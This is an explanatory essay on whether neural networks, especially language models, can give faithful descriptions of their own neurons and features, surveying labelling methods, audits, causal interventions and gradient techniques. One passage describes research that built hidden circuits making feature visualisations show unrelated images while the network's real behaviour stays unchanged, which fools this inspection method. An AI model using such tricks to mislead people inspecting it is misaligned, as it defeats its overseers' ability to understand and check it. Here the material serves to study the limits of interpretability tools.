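# Whether a neural network can give faithful explanations of its own units

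## What is being asked when a network is asked about one of its own units?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers used in the arithmetic, and nobody decides beforehand what any part of the network will be for. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts do, often by attaching short descriptions to them ("snow", "city names", "text in Korean"). The network under study is now often a language model, which can write, so researchers have begun to get these descriptions from the network or a copy of it. Such a description may match what the part does, or it may be a sentence that any fluent model could have written from a hint about the topic.

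### Neurons, directions and features

The neuron is the smallest part of a network that researchers usually name. It multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight fixed by training, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with incoming values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The products add up to 0.666, which is the neuron's activation on this input. With the same weights, a different input gives a different activation.

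Researchers also study directions. A direction is a fixed way of combining many of a layer's numbers into one, so it too has a single activation on each input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for both neurons and directions, and excludes larger components, such as attention heads, whose activity is more than one number. Researchers also use "activation" for the entire list of numbers at one layer and one position in the text. That list can have thousands of entries and reflects many units at once, so putting the whole list into words does not by itself describe any single unit.

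Much of this research concerns the residual stream of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, the residual stream, at each token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's embedding, which is the list of numbers that represents the token, and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back in, so what it adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Researchers are interested in directions in this space because the individual coordinates have no special significance. If one rotated the whole space, along with the matrices that connect to it, the network would behave exactly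 as before.

Neurons have a special standing because the function that removes negative values acts on each of them separately, but many neurons are active on several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also cites a neuron in an image classifier that was active on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A likely reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Any one neuron would then help represent many features.

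A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo the mixing. From an activation vector x it computes a long list of feature activations f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is a fixed direction and b is a constant. The training penalises the distance between x and the rebuilt version, and also the total size of the f values, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and obtained, depending on the run, between 512 and 131,072 features. Many of these had a much clearer theme than the neurons did.

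However, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that somebody has to name SAE features after training, because the training rewards reconstruction, and directions that no person could understand would score just as well. The training also doesn't take into account how a direction affects the rest of the network. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks really consist of such features or whether the features are a convenient description.

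Researchers also still study neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, on making verbs agree with their subjects. They let a small set of neurons work normally and held the others at their average values. With a good method for choosing the set, about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form, so neurons did roughly as well as SAE features. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the original network, whereas an SAE only approximates it and leaves an error that nobody has interpreted. The choice between the two is still open, and most of the questions about self-explanation apply to both.

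### What there is to explain

Smoke, steam and burnt toast can all set off a smoke alarm. The alarm then sounds a siren, and in some buildings it also releases the fire doors and calls the fire brigade. A tenant who has only observed what sets it off doesn't know whether it calls anyone, and a neighbour who knows only the siren can't tell whether the cause was a fire or a hot shower.

A unit's causal role in a network consists of which inputs make it active and what its activity changes in the later layers and the output. A trigger description states the first, and an effect description states the second. Bricken and colleagues require both of a useful feature, and also require the two to be consistent with each other. Oikarinen and colleagues say that most published explanations cover only the trigger, and they define the aim of such an explanation as a readable approximation of the function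 from input to activation.

Observation alone can show much of what activates a unit, since researchers can run any number of texts through the network and record the unit's response. To establish what effect the unit has, they have to intervene by setting its activation by hand and seeing what changes. Networks are unusually well suited to this kind of study. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* notes that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input.

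Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Feucht and Bau report that, in a network that classifies photographs of places, ablating a single "snow" unit lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent.

Patching replaces a unit's activation with the one it had on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving an activation, and copying it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the score for "Paris" then rises relative to the score for "Rome", the activation carries information about the landmark. Ablation is less specific, because it disturbs the output if the activation matters for anything, even for encoding that the sentence is in English.

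Steering increases a unit's activation. In an image generator that Feucht and Bau describe, turning up certain units made the network draw extra doors, but only where a door made sense and not, for example, in the sky. Even a correct description of a unit's effect may therefore need to include the contexts in which the effect occurs.

### Faithful, plausible and post hoc

The standard terms for judging explanations come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual process. The paper is about explanations of a model's predictions, but the distinction also applies to units. An account of a unit is faithful if it matches the unit's causal role, even if people find the account dull or odd.

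Jacovi and Goldberg's example of plausibility without faithfulness is close to the present subject. Suppose engineers attach a text generator to a model and train the generator on human-written explanations to explain the model's decisions. It will learn to write explanations like those people write, but nothing in the training makes these match the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore hold that human judges should have no part in measuring faithfulness, since a judge who could tell whether an explanation was right would not have needed it.

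An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. A system could highlight words in the input to show what mattered, but choose random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misreport what the model relied on.

Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires evidence from outside the explanation. Šekrst and Geld take as their benchmark an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labeled "Texas" was active while the model computed its answer, "Austin". When the experimenters suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, the swap could easily have produced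 a different answer. One limitation is that the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the original, although the answer "Sacramento" came from the original.

Jacovi and Goldberg apply "post hoc" to any technique that interprets a model after training, which would cover nearly everything in this field. The worry about self-explanation involves a narrower sense, in which the explainer bases its account of a unit on general knowledge or the surrounding context, and not on the unit. Such an account can still be correct by luck. If the rest of a prompt is about winter holidays, "snow" is a decent guess for almost any unit that a researcher is likely to ask about, but a correct guess would not show how well the same explainer performs on the next unit. Researchers therefore need to check both whether an account is true of the unit and whether it depends on the unit.

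Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no explanation will meet a strict standard of faithfulness, because every explanation simplifies, and they call for judging faithfulness by degree. This suits descriptions of units. A description may be right about the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, be too broad for those that activate it weakly, and omit the unit's effects.

### Ways of asking, and where the words come from

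A unit produces only one number per input and cannot produce words, so another part of its network, a different network, or a person has to write any sentence about it. The ways of asking about a unit differ mainly in which of these writes the answer.

The most direct way to ask a network about one of its units is to insert the unit into a prompt. The researcher writes a question such as "What is the meaning of X?" and, at the position of X, supplies the unit's direction in place of a word's embedding. The layers process it much as they would a word, and the network continues the text. SelfIE, one such method, requires no training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses SelfIE for comparison, inserting each direction at five strengths, from its original size to fifty times that, and keeping the best answer, because the results depend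 heavily on the strength. The rest of the network produces the words of the answer under the direction's influence. The answer is therefore an effect of the direction, but in an artificial setting, since the direction comes from a middle layer and is inserted where the network ordinarily receives words. The answer need not describe what the unit does in its usual place.

A second approach is to train an explainer. Li and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the target model, continuing its training on a new task, so that it can say which inputs activate a given direction at a given layer. They concede in a footnote that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, because the target stays fixed while the copy changes, so the network that answers is no longer quite the one being explained. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, keep more of the original network unchanged. They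 add an SAE feature's direction to the activations at one layer, freeze the network up to that layer and train only the layers after it.

What such an explainer learns depends on the example answers it is trained on. In both projects these come from Neuronpedia, a collection of labels for SAE features. The labels describe what triggers each feature, as inferred by a model from example texts. Meng and colleagues therefore warn that agreement with a label does not show that an explanation is correct. *SAEExplainer* (2026) adds a stage that scores candidate explanations against the feature's real activations and trains the explainer to prefer the better ones. This is a firmer test, but it still covers only triggers. Li and colleagues also ask about effects by training explainers to predict the outcome of patching, but they patch whole activation vectors rather than single units.

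A gradient measures how much one quantity changes when another changes by a tiny amount. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes two that are relevant here. The gradient of the unit with respect to the input shows which parts of the input would raise or lower its activation, and so helps identify what triggers the unit. The gradient of some measure of the output with respect to the unit helps identify the unit's effects. For example, if the score for "ski resort" has a gradient of 2 with respect to the snow unit, raising the unit by 0.1 should raise the score by about 0.2, at least for small changes. These numbers come from the network's own arithmetic, not from a verbal account that could be made up. But somebody still has to turn them into a description, and that person can make mistakes.

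A model can also be asked to report on a unit that is already active in it, either because the input triggered the unit or because a researcher is steering it while the model works on something else. The prompt has no slot containing the unit, so the model has to detect its own internal state and name it. Meng and colleagues, citing work by Lindsey, call this ability unreliable and sensitive to how it is elicited. The same network in which the unit is active produces the report, without being retrained to do so.

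Asking a network about one of its units differs from asking a chatbot why it gave a certain answer, which isn't a question about any particular unit. Li and colleagues note that chatbots' replies to such questions are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation that produced the answer. This is a reason to be cautious about explanations of units too, but it isn't direct evidence about them, because inserting a unit's direction into the model gives it information that a chatbot's user doesn't supply.

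Asking a network about its own unit also differs from the most common way of describing units, in which an outside model reads texts that strongly activate the unit and writes down what they have in common. The outside model receives only the texts and the unit's activations on them, not the unit or its direction.

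## Does knowing what excites a unit tell you what it does?

Researchers usually grade a network's explanation of its own unit against a description of what excites the unit, such as the labels Li, Meng and their colleagues used to train their explainers. Most of these descriptions come from a procedure that a team at OpenAI introduced in 2023.

### How a label gets its score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set out to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They used a much larger model, GPT-4, to write and check the labels. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the steps in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text, recorded each neuron's activation at every token, and picked out the excerpts on which it was most active. GPT-4 read some of these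 excerpts, with the activations written beside the tokens, and proposed a short label such as "days of the week". The team also tried random excerpts, but GPT-4 wrote better labels from those on which the neuron was most active.

GPT-4 then acted as a simulator. Given the label and a new excerpt without the activations, it predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. If the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 5, 0 and 10, a prediction of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 2 gets the top score of 1, because the two series rise and fall in proportion and correlation ignores scale.

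OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a short summary of the same work, reports that the vast majority of labels scored poorly, though more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. In layer 10, neurons averaged 0.147 on a mix of strongly activating and random excerpts. The team also searched that layer for easy-to-explain directions by repeatedly adjusting each direction to fit its label better, and these averaged 0.718.

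A high score means that someone who knows the label can predict the unit's activity on text like the sample, but they may still not know what the activity is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron could be preparing the model to start the next word with a capital letter or helping to count sentences. The label "full stops" would fit perfectly and get the same score in either case.

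Bills and colleagues also proposed a score that uses an intervention. They replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measure how far the model's predictions shift, relative to the shift from holding the neuron at its average:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

Here D is the average difference between the altered and original next-token probabilities. The score penalises a label only for errors that affect the output. But it still tests only how well the label describes what activates the unit, since a label that predicted every activation exactly would score 1 even if it left out the unit's effects. The score also takes a lot of compute, so the team relied mainly on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

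Researchers still use the procedure. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes labelling followed by simulation as the way to interpret SAE features. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash writes the labels from 32-token windows around each feature's highest activations. Labelling has also become cheaper. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

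### An audit of the best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked the labels of 300 neurons, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored highest (at least 0.8). They read each label as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the label and on nothing else.

Their first test used observation alone. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. The label's precision is the share of these sentences that activated the neuron. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether it fitted the label. The label's recall is the share that did. In a manual check, more than 95 per cent of the test sentences were valid.

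Average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the text that fitted a label failed to activate its neuron. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the text that activated a neuron didn't fit its label. The labels did carry information, since their combined score was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with neurons at random. But among these 300 neurons, higher simulation scores were not associated with better results (the correlation was −0.1). Part of the reason may be that all 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that makes a correlation harder to detect.

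GPT-4's label for one neuron, "days of the week", left out the preposition "on". The neuron was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and it tended to be inactive on days that did not. Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about equally active when Huang and colleagues replaced words such as "minor" with their opposites.

Huang and colleagues also explain how a wrong label can get a perfect score. A neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score is based on five excerpts with top activations, which all contain "2000", and five random excerpts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5 per cent chance that any of the random excerpts does. The label will therefore almost always get a perfect score, although it is wrong about 2001.

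The second test was an intervention. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, then giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues built two such tasks for each of several concepts, including numbers, verbs and places, and used only inputs that the model handled correctly. For each task, they ran 256 pairs of prompts and counted how often replacing the activations produced the expected answer.

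Huang and colleagues patched sets of neurons, from 1 per cent of those in a layer up to all of them. They compared three ways of choosing the set: using GPT-4's labels and scores to find neurons for the concept, choosing at random, and choosing the neurons whose measured activations best matched the concept in the test inputs. On most tasks, the labels did no better than random choice. They did better for numbers, but still far worse than measured activations. Patching all the neurons had strong effects, especially in the first layer, where the best-matching 20 per cent produced 80 per cent of the effect. On no task did patching a single neuron change the model's answer in the expected way.

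A neuron's triggers are still related to its effects. The ranking by measured activations also used only information about triggers, and it identified neurons that mattered, although being computed on the test inputs gave it an advantage. Many of the labels probably failed the intervention test because they were wrong about the triggers. The audit also covers only the neurons of a model from 2019.

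### Why the most active examples mislead

The errors begin with the choice of examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an earlier language model. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences in a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with dates. In a collection of novels, they described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a case or a pocket. Someone who saw only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron a clear label.

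To find out how common this was, the researchers marked patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-ten sets for neurons and in 14 per cent of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text. The most awkward result was that both annotators also found a pattern in 82 per cent of the top-ten sets for directions picked at random.

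Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Different collections of sentences also occupy different regions of the space, so the furthest sentences come from a different neighbourhood in each. A pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the direction for anything. However, the "neurons" in this study are coordinates of BERT's output vector, which have no special status compared with other directions. Random directions might do worse against neurons that have their own activation function, or against SAE features.

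Even when a unit's top examples point to something real, they cover only a small part of what the unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero, recorded how much the accuracy and the loss (a measure of error) changed on each image, and added up the changes over all the images. They then calculated how much of the total came from the images that activated the neuron most.

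| Images, ranked by the neuron's activation | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

The top 0.2 per cent is 100 images, and one popular labelling method uses only 15. Each of the top 100 accounts, on average, for seven or eight times as much of the neuron's effect as the average image. But they are so few that nearly all of the effect occurs on other images, which may have a different subject. One neuron in a late layer was most active on snow and skiing and moderately active on dog-like animals. A label based on its top images would leave out the dogs.

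Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations. One of their descriptions begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. This better describes what activates the neuron, but it still doesn't explain what the neuron contributes to the classification.

Labels for SAE features have similar faults. The forum post *Automating interpretability with agents* reports a check of 50 features. It attributes labels that are too narrow or too broad to the same practice of writing labels from top examples, without checking weaker activations or similar texts that leave the feature inactive.

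### Describing a unit by its effect

Another approach is to describe a unit by its effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that was active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it made the model write about war. Both facts are needed for the right description, which is that the feature promotes "war" in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

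They tested two ways of producing effect descriptions. The first, VocabProj, multiplies the unit's direction by the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The result shows which tokens the unit would promote or suppress if its contribution went straight to the output. GPT-4o mini then reads the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens and writes a description. The projection takes a single matrix multiplication, but it leaves out whatever the later layers do with the unit's contribution, which may be why the method worked less well for units in early layers. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, also point out that common words often have long vectors in the unembedding matrix, so they can score highest for many unrelated features.

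The second method, TokenChange, actually intervenes on the unit. It sets the unit to a high value while the model runs on 32 short passages, then lists the tokens whose scores change most on average. The later layers work as usual, so the list includes the unit's indirect effects through them.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these with labels from top examples on several thousand SAE features and neurons in four language models. Each description had to pass two tests. For the trigger test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced the higher average activation. For the effect test, the researchers steered the model with the unit while it continued prompts such as "I think", and repeated this with two other randomly chosen units. GPT-4o mini then had to pick which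 of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Labels from top examples did better on the trigger test and effect descriptions did better on the effect test, often by wide margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three methods gave better results on both tests than any one of them, except on the trigger test for the neurons of one Llama model. The labels that did best there were ones another group had selected from several candidates by simulation score, as one would expect from that selection method.

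The effect test only requires a description to fit the steered texts better than it fits texts from two random units, so a roughly correct topic may be enough. Even so, the best descriptions passed only about 66 per cent of the time for features of the residual stream and 45 to 50 per cent for units inside the layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the test fairly noisy and suggest that units inside the layers may be harder to steer because each layer changes the residual stream only gradually.

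They also read the two kinds of description side by side for 100 SAE features:

| Relation between trigger description and VocabProj description | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Essentially the same | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| Effect is a broader version of the trigger | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One feature in the second group was active on references to political events but promoted tokens about days, weeks and months. On these figures, knowing what activates a feature is enough to know its effect in about four cases out of ten, and gives a useful hint in most of the others. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers considered only descriptions that had passed both tests.

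A description of a feature's effects can sometimes help find an input that activates it when none was known. In some SAEs, up to 29 per cent of features appear "dead", meaning that no text in the dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these, worked out which tokens each one promotes or suppresses, and used the results to build 1,600 test inputs per feature. They activated 62 per cent of the dead features in the residual stream but only 9 per cent of those inside the layers. Most of the successful inputs were a start-of-text marker and one other token, so it is unclear how many of these features ordinary writing would ever activate.

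Other researchers have since tested descriptions against both what triggers a feature and what the feature does. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, score descriptions by how well they account for the results of steering, and find that this explains some features that trigger-based scores miss. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an earlier version of that work as finding a negative correlation between the two kinds of score, so features that score well on one may score worse on the other. *SAEExplainer* trains its explainer on triggers but grades the explanations with both of Gur-Arieh's tests. For image models, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) reports that an explainer does better on four measures when it receives the results of steering as well as the images that most excite the feature.

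*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) notes that most evaluations still test only whether a description predicts activations. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) argues that descriptions without a causal test are "candidates rather than findings", whether they come from SAE features or from a model that describes whole activation vectors in words. This seems right, but it makes the choice of causal test important, and the simplest one can give the wrong answer.

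### Two units that do the same job

Imagine a network in which two units, a and b, both detect city names, and the output is whichever of them is larger:

output = max(a, b)

On a sentence about Paris, both units have an activation of 2, so the output is 2. Setting only a or only b to zero leaves the output at 2, because max(0, 2) = 2. Setting both to zero lowers it to 0.

"City names" describes exactly what activates a, and it would get a perfect simulation score. The two units together produce the entire output, but each compensates when the other is removed. A researcher who ablates only a will therefore measure no effect, and may mistakenly conclude that a is idle or that the label is wrong.

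Other interventions do reveal what a does. Raising a to 3 raises the output to 3, and removing a after b has been removed lowers the output from 2 to 0. Removing a therefore lowers the output by 0 if a is removed first and by 2 if b is removed first, which averages to 1. The same is true of b, and the two averages add up to the full output of 2. Unit a keeps the output from falling below a's own value, but this makes a difference only when b is lower than a, so a correct description of a's effect has to include that condition.

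Redundancy of this kind could explain why Huang and colleagues changed the model's answers by patching whole layers but never by patching one neuron. Alternatively, many neurons may each supply a small part of the answer. If 100 units each contributed 0.02 to a total output of 2, removing one would lower it to 1.98, too small a change to alter the next word. Removing units in growing groups would help to distinguish the two explanations. The output would fall steadily if each unit made a small contribution, but stay level until the last copy was removed if the units were redundant.

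Oikarinen and Weng removed one neuron at a time, so their measurements have the same weakness. A photograph full of snow probably activates several snow-related neurons, so the classifier can lose one of them and still recognise a ski slope. If so, the top examples would account for more of what the neuron does than the 1.5 per cent in the table, and ablating single neurons would not show how much more.

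## What do gradients reveal about a unit's role, and where do they mislead?

Ablating units one at a time can mislead, and it is slow because every unit needs its own run of the network. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could change individually on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Gradients take much less computation. Backpropagation, the calculation engineers use to train networks, starts at the output and works back through the layers to find how sensitive the output is to everything before it. One backward pass gives a gradient for every unit.

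For a unit with activation a, in a network with input x and an output score y, the gradient ∂a/∂x gives evidence about what triggers the unit, and ∂y/∂a about its effects.

### Making an image that excites a unit

Feature visualisation uses ∂a/∂x to build an input that activates the unit very strongly. The procedure starts with an image of random noise and runs it through the network. The gradient gives, for each pixel, how much the unit's activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The program then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times:

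new x = x + (step size) · ∂a/∂x

Suppose an image had only two pixels and the activation were 3x₁ − x₂. The gradient would be 3 for the first pixel and −1 for the second. With a step size of 0.1, the first pixel goes up by 0.3, the second goes down by 0.1, and the activation rises by 1.

On its own, the loop tends to end in patterns that look like noise to a person, so researchers add penalties that favour smoother, more natural pictures, and the result depends partly on those penalties. The method is harder to apply to text because text consists of separate tokens, and a small step away from one token's embedding doesn't arrive at another token. The experiments below all used image classifiers.

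Advocates of the method hope that it isolates what the unit responds to. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include the rest of the face, so the photographs that activate a unit most may not show whether it responds to the eyes or to the rest of the face. A synthetic image could contain only the eyes.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people learn from example images what activates a unit. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit in Inception V1, a standard classifier, and made two copies with a square patch covering a different part of each. In one copy the patch lowered the unit's activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Most first saw nine reference images for the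 unit, which were synthetic visualisations, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. A control group saw no reference images.

Guessing would give 50 per cent. People without reference images got 60 per cent right, and people with synthetic visualisations got 67 or 68 per cent (the paper gives both figures). People with other kinds of reference image did about as well, at 66 to 67 per cent. Simple rules that ignored the unit, such as choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible, reached 63 per cent. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because the two first authors took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the paid participants.

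The visualisations carried some information about the unit, but no more than ordinary photographs did. People did well on one unit that responded to a yellow and black pattern, but were near chance on many others. The test used only one network and one patch size, and a square patch can't separate features that overlap. Still, predicting the effect of hiding part of the input is a modest demand on a method that is supposed to reveal what causes a unit to activate.

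### Units with the wrong picture

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks in which the visualisation of a unit was unrelated to its normal behaviour. Their method works because the optimisation that produces the visualisation starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph.

They began with two existing units in the last layer of Inception V1, F for feathers and D for doughnuts. They added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Two intermediate units and a new output unit, A, complete the circuit. In simplified form, with k a very large number,

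A = max(0, D − k·E) + max(0, F − k·(1 − E))

On a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. The unit therefore responds to feathers but not to doughnuts. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The gradient then points only towards doughnuts, so the finished picture shows a doughnut. By replacing D with a fixed pattern, the researchers could make units display the Mona Lisa. When they applied the trick to every unit in the last layer, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent, because E is correct 99.49 per cent of the time.

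Another trick needed no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the highest value seen on photographs. All 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, then had almost the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Such circuits have to be built deliberately, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered Inception V1. If a synthetic "cat" image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. They scored this similarity on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthetic images scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and similarity rose only in the last third. They tested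 visualisations of units in the last layer, whose classes are known. Visualisations of early units, which respond to simpler things such as edges, might do better.

The researchers then asked when one could be certain that a visualisation is a good guide. At best, the loop finds the input that gives the highest activation or, run in reverse, the lowest. Knowing where a function peaks generally reveals little about its other values. For example, x and x¹⁰ both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.8 the first is 0.8 and the second is about 0.11. Someone who knew only the two extremes couldn't tell whether the activation at 0.8 was high or low.

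Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem persists even if one knows that the function is a neural network, only ever rises, or is convex. For any such function, there is another with the same extremes for which the prediction would be no better than always guessing the midpoint. A guarantee is possible if the function is constant or a straight line with a single input. If the function is known not to change steeply, one can at least tell whether an activation will be closer to the top or the bottom of its range. These are worst cases, and real units may behave better, but a researcher would need other evidence to know that. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

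The gradients in the fooling circuits all correctly gave the direction in which A would increase at each noisy image on the way to the doughnut. The error came from assuming that the unit would respond to photographs the same way.

### Estimating a unit's effect from a slope

The gradient ∂y/∂a makes it possible to estimate the result of patching without doing the patching. Suppose a unit has activation a on the original prompt and a′ on another prompt. If everything else stays fixed, the output score depends on the unit's value alone, and one can write it as a series around a:

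y(a′) = y(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂y/∂a + ½ (a′ − a)² · ∂²y/∂a² + …

Dropping everything after the slope leaves

change in y ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂y/∂a

Researchers call this estimate attribution patching. If a unit has an activation of 3 on the sentence about the Colosseum and 5 on the one about the Louvre, and the slope of the score for "Paris" is 0.4, the estimate is (5 − 3) × 0.4 = 0.8. If the unit is ablated to zero instead, a′ is 0 and the estimate is −a · ∂y/∂a. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute the estimates for every unit in the network.

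The estimate is exact only when y changes along a straight line as the unit moves. A simple function shows how badly it can go wrong:

f(h) = 1 − max(0, 1 − h)

Suppose an output f rises from 0 to 1 as a unit's activation h goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At h = 2 the function is saturated, meaning that a small change in h doesn't change f, so the gradient is 0. Attribution patching therefore predicts that ablating the unit will have no effect. But setting h to 0 lowers f from 1 to 0, so the unit was responsible for the entire output.

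Integrated gradients avoid this error by averaging the slope along the path from a baseline to the current value and multiplying by the distance. For a path from 0 to 2, one could measure the slope at ten points, 0.1, 0.3 and so on up to 1.9. The slope is 1 at the five points below 1 and 0 at the five above. The average is ½, and 2 × ½ = 1, which is the true effect of the ablation. The result depends on the baseline, however. If the baseline were 1.5 instead of 0, every slope would be 0 and so would the result.

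For a single unit moved by itself, integrated gradients can never add anything to a real intervention, because the area under the slope is by definition the difference between the two end values. One run with h set to 0 gives the same answer. The method is more useful when many units change together. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) applies it to hidden units by moving the input in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. For unit a and pixel i, the result, called conductance, is

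(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫ (∂y/∂a) · (∂a/∂xᵢ) dt

where x′ is the baseline and t runs from 0 to 1 along the path. The formula joins the two gradients, since it multiplies how far the pixel moves the unit by how far the unit moves the output. Added up over all pixels, the (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂a/∂xᵢ terms are just the rate at which the unit changes along the path, so the total becomes ∫ (∂y/∂a) · (da/dt) dt. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, use this equivalence to calculate it far more cheaply, with ordinary gradients on the hidden layer.

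A unit has a high total only if it changes during the part of the path where the output is sensitive to it. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024), which applies the method to a model that ranks search results, likewise describes units that react while the output stays level as unimportant to the decision.

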